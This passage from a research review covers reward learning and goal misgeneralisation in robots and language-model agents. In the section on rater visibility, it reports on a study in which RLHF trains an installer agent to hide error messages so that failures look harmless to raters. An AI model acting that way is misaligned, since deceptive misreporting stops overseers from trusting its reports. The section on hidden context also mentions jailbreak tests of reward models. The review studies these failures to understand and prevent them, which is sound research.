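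Tian, Wu and Bajcsy argue that even if pretrained models have learned about accidents from the web, web videos rarely show which robot behaviour people would penalise. They also argue that although cameras miss things that matter, such as force, people can judge these recordings without feeling the forces. Having the model flag when it is uncertain is a more practical alternative, but with only good examples it is hard to check how often the model gives bad behaviour a high reward. Robometer's results support Tian, Wu and Bajcsy's position, since training on real failures raised its τ from 0.54 to 0.64 on new scenes. Its developers acknowledge that it was not trained to recognise safety-critical states.

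### Doing the task and doing it her way

A robot can deliver the coffee and still take a route the person dislikes. Benchmarks mostly test whether a model recognises the delivery:

| Test | What the model or policy must do | Does it test completion? | Does it test one person's wishes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *RoboReward* | Match a grade for the final state | Yes | No |
| Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues | Rank successful, poor and failed attempts | Yes | No |
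| Liang, Lin and colleagues | Tell the state of the task from misleading cues | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Track progress, mistakes and recovery | Yes | No |
| Tian, Wu and Bajcsy | Agree with a human evaluator | Yes | Partly |

The last row is marked "partly" because each ranking reflects one evaluator's judgement, including her views on safety and quality, but the model's input includes nothing about her beyond the instruction. *D&A* (2026), a newer method, has a vision-language model describe a video before assessing it. Its test is of the same kind as those in the first rows. The test uses 54 attempts at 14 tasks, and half of the attempts are failures. Each instruction is worded in ten ways.

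When a task's steps can be done in several orders, a model scores well on RoboValue if it gives each step the same credit in every order. This is sensible for judging completion, but it favours models that ignore personal preferences about order. Such a model would be wrong for someone who wants the table wiped before the plates go down but didn't say so.

More training data can't solve this problem. A model that receives only a video and an instruction must give the same score to everyone who uses those words. Suppose 70% of the people who say "bring me the coffee" prefer a wide route around the laptop and 30% prefer the short one. The best possible model agrees with 70% of them. In general, if a share q prefers one of two attempts, the limit is

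max(q, 1 − q)

If people include a wish such as "stay away from the laptop" in the instruction, it becomes part of the named task. This removes the limit only if the model applies those words correctly. All three models failed to do so in the video with the lid, where they gave high scores despite the instruction to avoid the bowl.

Other work does address how a person wants a task done, mostly by training policies. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) has 312 simulated tasks that pair the same goal with different requirements for how to achieve it. It tests policies, but its data also record whether each preference was satisfied, so researchers could probably use it to test reward models too. *TacStyle* (2026) uses language to specify how to do a task, such as picking up a bottle gently. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a policy learns named styles from labelled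 demonstrations of some tasks and applies them to tasks whose demonstrations lack these labels. The user then chooses from the same named styles.

### What the person still has to teach

Reward models trained on large robot datasets can often recognise from camera images that a robot has put the right object in the right place, even with a new robot or in a new room. Someone teaching a robot would then need fewer signals to explain what finishing the task looks like, and could use the rest to show how she wants it done.

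One way to combine the two would be to treat the general model's score as another feature:

R(τ) = w₀ · completion(τ) + w₁ · distance from laptop(τ) + w₂ · distance from edge(τ)

If two routes both deliver the mug, they get about the same completion score, so the choice between them depends on the weights w₁ and w₂, which have to come from the person's demonstrations or comparisons. If the laptop stood at the edge of the table throughout teaching, a million videos of other tables wouldn't show whether she cares about distance from the laptop or from the edge. They could at most suggest which one people usually care about.

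She also has to specify how w₀ is balanced against the other weights, because a general model can't predict how much delay or risk of failure she would accept for a wider detour. A frame-by-frame progress score may even penalise the detour. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that a score based on similarity to the goal can treat a necessary step backwards, such as letting go to get a better grip, as lost progress.

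Fine-tuning the whole model on one person's preferences might remove the need to list features, but it is not yet reliable with only a handful of signals. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on a new dataset of robot failures and corrections, τ rose from 0.44 to 0.80, but the dataset had 11,000 trajectories and its labels described success and failure, not one person's preferences.

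## What this implies for the goals of other learned agents

A robot that plans with a learned reward pursues that reward directly, so when it pursues the wrong goal, the fault usually lies in the reward. Developers of chatbots and many other agents use the reward only to train a policy, which then acts without it. These agents can therefore end up with the wrong goal in two ways. The reward may not capture what people wanted, or training may produce a policy that pursues something other than the reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these failures goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation.

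The robot experiments in earlier sections mostly concern misspecification. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot, for example, successfully pursued a reward that was wrong.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

The best-known example of goal misgeneralisation comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game where a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which in every training level lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, and it generally ignored the coin.

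The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour learning one over the other. The example of the laptop that always stood at the table's edge has the same ambiguity, but here there is no learned reward, and training produces a policy that fits one of the two explanations.

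The coin had some influence on the agent, which missed it less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. Goal misgeneralisation also became much less common when the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

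Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by two conditions. The policy gets a low reward in the new environment, and its trajectories τ satisfy, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The left side is the probability of the trajectory if the policy pursues some reward, averaged over possible rewards. The right side is its probability under an arbitrary policy, averaged over possible policies. Comparing the two separates an agent that competently goes to the wrong place from one that gets stuck. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify how low the reward has to be.

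One way to model a learned agent's pursuit of a goal is with the maximum-entropy formula that inverse reinforcement learning applies to people. Researchers inferring an agent's goal therefore face the same ambiguity as a robot watching a demonstrator. "Go right" and "go to the wall" both explain the CoinRun agent's behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first.

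### How many unusual levels training needs

Randomly placed coins helped because an agent that always went right would miss some of them and lose reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study how common such levels have to be in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Suppose a mouse in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99% of the training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the policy is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce this mouse. The mouse may then get almost no reward when the cheese is somewhere else in every level.

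One remedy is to change the mix of training levels. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the policy's regret is largest. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. If the policy's regret is at most ε in the worst level, its average regret is also at most ε under any mix of levels.

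The researchers tested this in three maze games. With ordinary training on random levels, the agent pursued the wrong goal until the levels that separate the two goals made up about 10% of training in two games and about 1% in the third. The strongest adversary prevented this in all three games at every proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it did so using the exact best possible score for each level. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game, where the agent has to collect keys and open chests.

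The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels, which often isn't true of a learned reward. If the laptop stood at the table's edge throughout teaching, the robot's reward may be wrong when somebody moves it. An adversary would find those scenes, and training on them would make the policy follow the wrong reward more faithfully. Abdel Sadek and colleagues minimise worst-case regret over levels with a known reward, while Lazzati and Metelli minimise it over the rewards that fit the data. An agent trained on a learned reward faces uncertainty about both the levels and the reward, a case that Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave to future work.

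### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, so an agent's goal may depend on more than the last stage. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with small agents in mazes. They trained 12 agents to reach a single object, such as a red cross, and 96 agents in two stages, with a different object to reach in each. They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, for 276 pairs of objects.

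The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly, given that training had never involved a choice between two rewarded objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score, as in the Bradley-Terry model. For 89.7% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

Preferences learned in the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. The order of the stages also mattered. If an agent learns to reach a red cross and then a red ring, the second stage strengthens its preference for red. It develops a weaker preference for rings than it would if the first goal had been another colour, because red already leads it to the goal. Two agents with the same final training can therefore have different preferences.

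It is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these experiments. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem, which matched the original goal only in colour, 89% of the time. Brown and Young found, however, that a simple model with a few variables could predict an agent's preferences from its training history, even for kinds of training not used to fit the model. It is unknown whether a similar approach would work for language models.

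### What the rater cannot see

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices, then train the language model on that reward. In the coffee example, the robot lacked information the person had about whether the mug was full. With language models, the rater is often the one who lacks information, because the model may read web pages and run programs that the rater never sees.

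*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software. The agent installs a graphics driver, for a reward of 1, and may then try to install a package called CUDA. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with a setting that hides error messages. If it fails with this setting on, the rater would want to subtract a further penalty r, but she sees only the log. When the log shows only the driver, she assigns probability p to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − p to its having stopped after the driver.

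Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, r is 1 and p is 50%:

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF trains the agent to hide errors, because a hidden failure looks to the rater as if it might be a harmless decision to stop. In this example the agent learns to hide errors whenever

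p < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the agent would learn to show errors only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a short log omits a failure.

A suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. If CUDA installs only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the driver. But if the rater is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure, she estimates the reward at −4.4 for stopping and −2.5 for a visible attempt. RLHF then trains the agent to make an attempt that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues prove that when raters see only part of what happened and RLHF produces the wrong policy, the policy either makes its results look better than they are or gives up reward to avoid looking worse than it is. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

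Developers could instead account for the rater's limited view when fitting the reward. This produced the right policy in three of Lang and colleagues' four simulated cases, though they attribute one of the three to luck. It failed in the case in the table. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the setting is on, so developers can learn only the average value of the two kinds of success from the ratings. If the rater thinks both equally likely, adding 10 to the value of one and subtracting 10 from the other changes none of her choices, but it could make hiding errors look best. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity changes which behaviour is optimal. The method also requires developers to know what the rater believes when she reads a log.

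These raters were simulated, but there is some evidence of the same problem with real ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct.

### Raters with different needs

Information can also be lost when developers pool the ratings of many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a rating but isn't in the reward model's input "hidden context". Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States, but most of its users come from richer families and would rather read about something else.

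Suppose 80% of students are well off and lose 0.1 when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 1. Mentioning it is worth 0.12 per student on average. But if every student picks the answer that suits them better, 80% of the choices favour leaving the grant out, and so does the learned reward.

Collecting more choices would not help. They would still split 80 to 20 if the low-income students gained only 0.2, but mentioning the grant would then be worth −0.04 on average, so the chatbot should leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons like these. With more than two answers, the standard method ranks each one by how often it wins against the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule under which raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

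Errors would help here, as they did with demonstrations. If the students were Boltzmann-rational, the well-off ones would choose almost at random because they have little at stake. 47% of choices would then favour leaving the grant out in the first case and 51% in the second, so the learned reward would be right both times. But this depends on errors following the Boltzmann formula, and on raters choosing at random when they don't care much.

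Asking raters to judge by different criteria has a similar effect. In one public dataset, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these choices and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer.

| Reward model (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Prefers the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt |
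| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness ratings only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, a range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, a range of scores, using the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The models in the last two rows learn a range of possible scores for each answer. An answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range because the two groups of raters disagree about it. Using the low end of the range penalises such answers, much as BROIL's robot avoids behaviour that scores badly under some plausible rewards. The method doesn't require knowing which criterion each rater used. But it penalises any answer that raters disagree about, so it could also steer the college chatbot away from the Pell Grant. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot on them.

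### When the inputs or the users change

A reward that works for one group of users can fail when the group changes. At a school where 80% of students come from low-income families, mentioning the Pell Grant would be worth 0.78 on average, but the chatbot would still leave it out.

Recent studies of reward models under distribution shift mostly change the inputs rather than the people, and their results are mixed. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues found that swapping the colours of two cubes caused large errors in their standard reward, but Shang and colleagues found that reward errors on very unlikely outputs did little harm.

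Including some training examples that break a spurious correlation doesn't always prevent a policy from relying on it. In one of Chen and colleagues' grid tasks, the goal was somewhere unusual in 10% of the training episodes. Policies trained on an ordinary learned reward still earned an average of only 3.5 when the goal moved. Choosing individual comparisons by information gain raised the average only to 3.6, while their own method, IMPEC, reached 7.2 from the same recordings.

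### Is the ambiguity a basic limit?

Some researchers see underdetermination as a basic limit of learning from feedback. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained in an environment that fits several goals may pursue the wrong one elsewhere. Lang and colleagues likewise argue that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can pick out the true reward from those that fit the ratings. On this view, more ratings of the same kind do not help, and developers need either different evidence or a justified assumption about what people want.

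These proofs show that a wrong goal is possible without showing that it is likely. They are compatible with the view that broad pretraining and explicit instructions will remove most of the ambiguity. A pretrained model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so it favours some of the goals that fit the feedback over others. Developers can also state the goal in words. GIFT's results with new objects support this view, as does the finding that Masked IRL needed far fewer demonstrations than a method without masks.

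There is also evidence against it. Many robot policies that started from networks pretrained on images and text carried out the old task when the instruction named a new object. Siththaranjan and colleagues built their reward models on a pretrained language model, and the one that gives each answer a single score still preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses Constitutional AI, which builds written principles into training, and notes that the experiments it cites don't establish that this works on long tasks.

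A direct test would give several models the same ambiguous feedback, vary their pretraining or instructions, and see which goal each pursues when the goals that fit the feedback conflict. Existing evidence suggests that the result depends on what the person wants. Pretraining probably resolves much of the ambiguity when someone wants what most people want and can say so, but it can't do this for a parent who treasures a paper ring and never mentions it.

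*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, rather than having a fixed list for an AI system to uncover. These preferences change with the context, and people may have no common scale for comparing, say, loyalty with money. A single reward may therefore fail to represent even one person's values. The paper accepts reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs. For a general assistant, it proposes standards suited to the assistant's role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on.

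A written standard for college advisers could require the college chatbot to mention grants that a student might qualify for, regardless of what most users prefer to read. But developers would still have to teach the model this standard through examples, instructions and training, and could fail to convey it accurately at any of these steps. A written standard helps mainly because people can inspect and debate it.

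Better inference can't settle this disagreement, because a system could learn someone's preferences perfectly and still be wrong to act on them. Evidence about whether people's choices fit any single reward function once the context changes would be more relevant. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' context-dependent features matched people's preferences fairly well, but that supports reward learning only for narrow tasks, where Zhi-Xuan and colleagues already accept it.

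### How far the comparison with robots goes

Robots and language models share the problem that several goals can fit the same evidence, and developers often use the Bradley-Terry formula to learn rewards for both. Language models have far more data, but more data of the same kind may not help identify the right goal. CoinRun generates new levels automatically, yet the agent learned to go right instead of to the coin until some training levels had the coin somewhere other than the right-hand end. Similarly, even a million ratings from people who see only the log can't be used to distinguish between goals that produce the same log.

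Language is a bigger difference. A robot that uses the four features of the coffee task can't represent "keep liquids away from electronics", while a language model can represent almost any goal that people can describe. The language model is therefore more likely to be able to learn the right goal, but also many wrong ones that fit the same feedback. Users can also correct a language model in ordinary words, and it can ask them what they meant.

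Small errors in a learned goal matter more in long tasks. Suppose the goal leads to a bad choice in one step out of 500, independently of the other steps. A task of 10 steps has about a 2% chance of containing a bad choice, and a task of 1,000 steps about 86%. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* warns that an error in the goal can affect many later actions before anybody notices it. Developers can train reward models to check each step, but the evidence that this works comes mainly from mathematics, where a step can be right or wrong on its own. In other tasks, an agent pursuing the wrong goal may take steps that each look reasonable.

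A language model's results are sometimes easier to check than a robot's. A program can run tests on code or verify a mathematical proof, so developers don't need to learn a reward from ratings for those tasks. The tests may still omit something the user wanted, and even a perfect test wouldn't rule out goal misgeneralisation, which occurred in CoinRun even though the reward was exact. Many other language model tasks are harder to check than a robot's. Someone watching a robot arm can usually see whether it spilled the coffee, but someone reading an agent's summary of a week's research may have to repeat much of the work to find out whether it is right.
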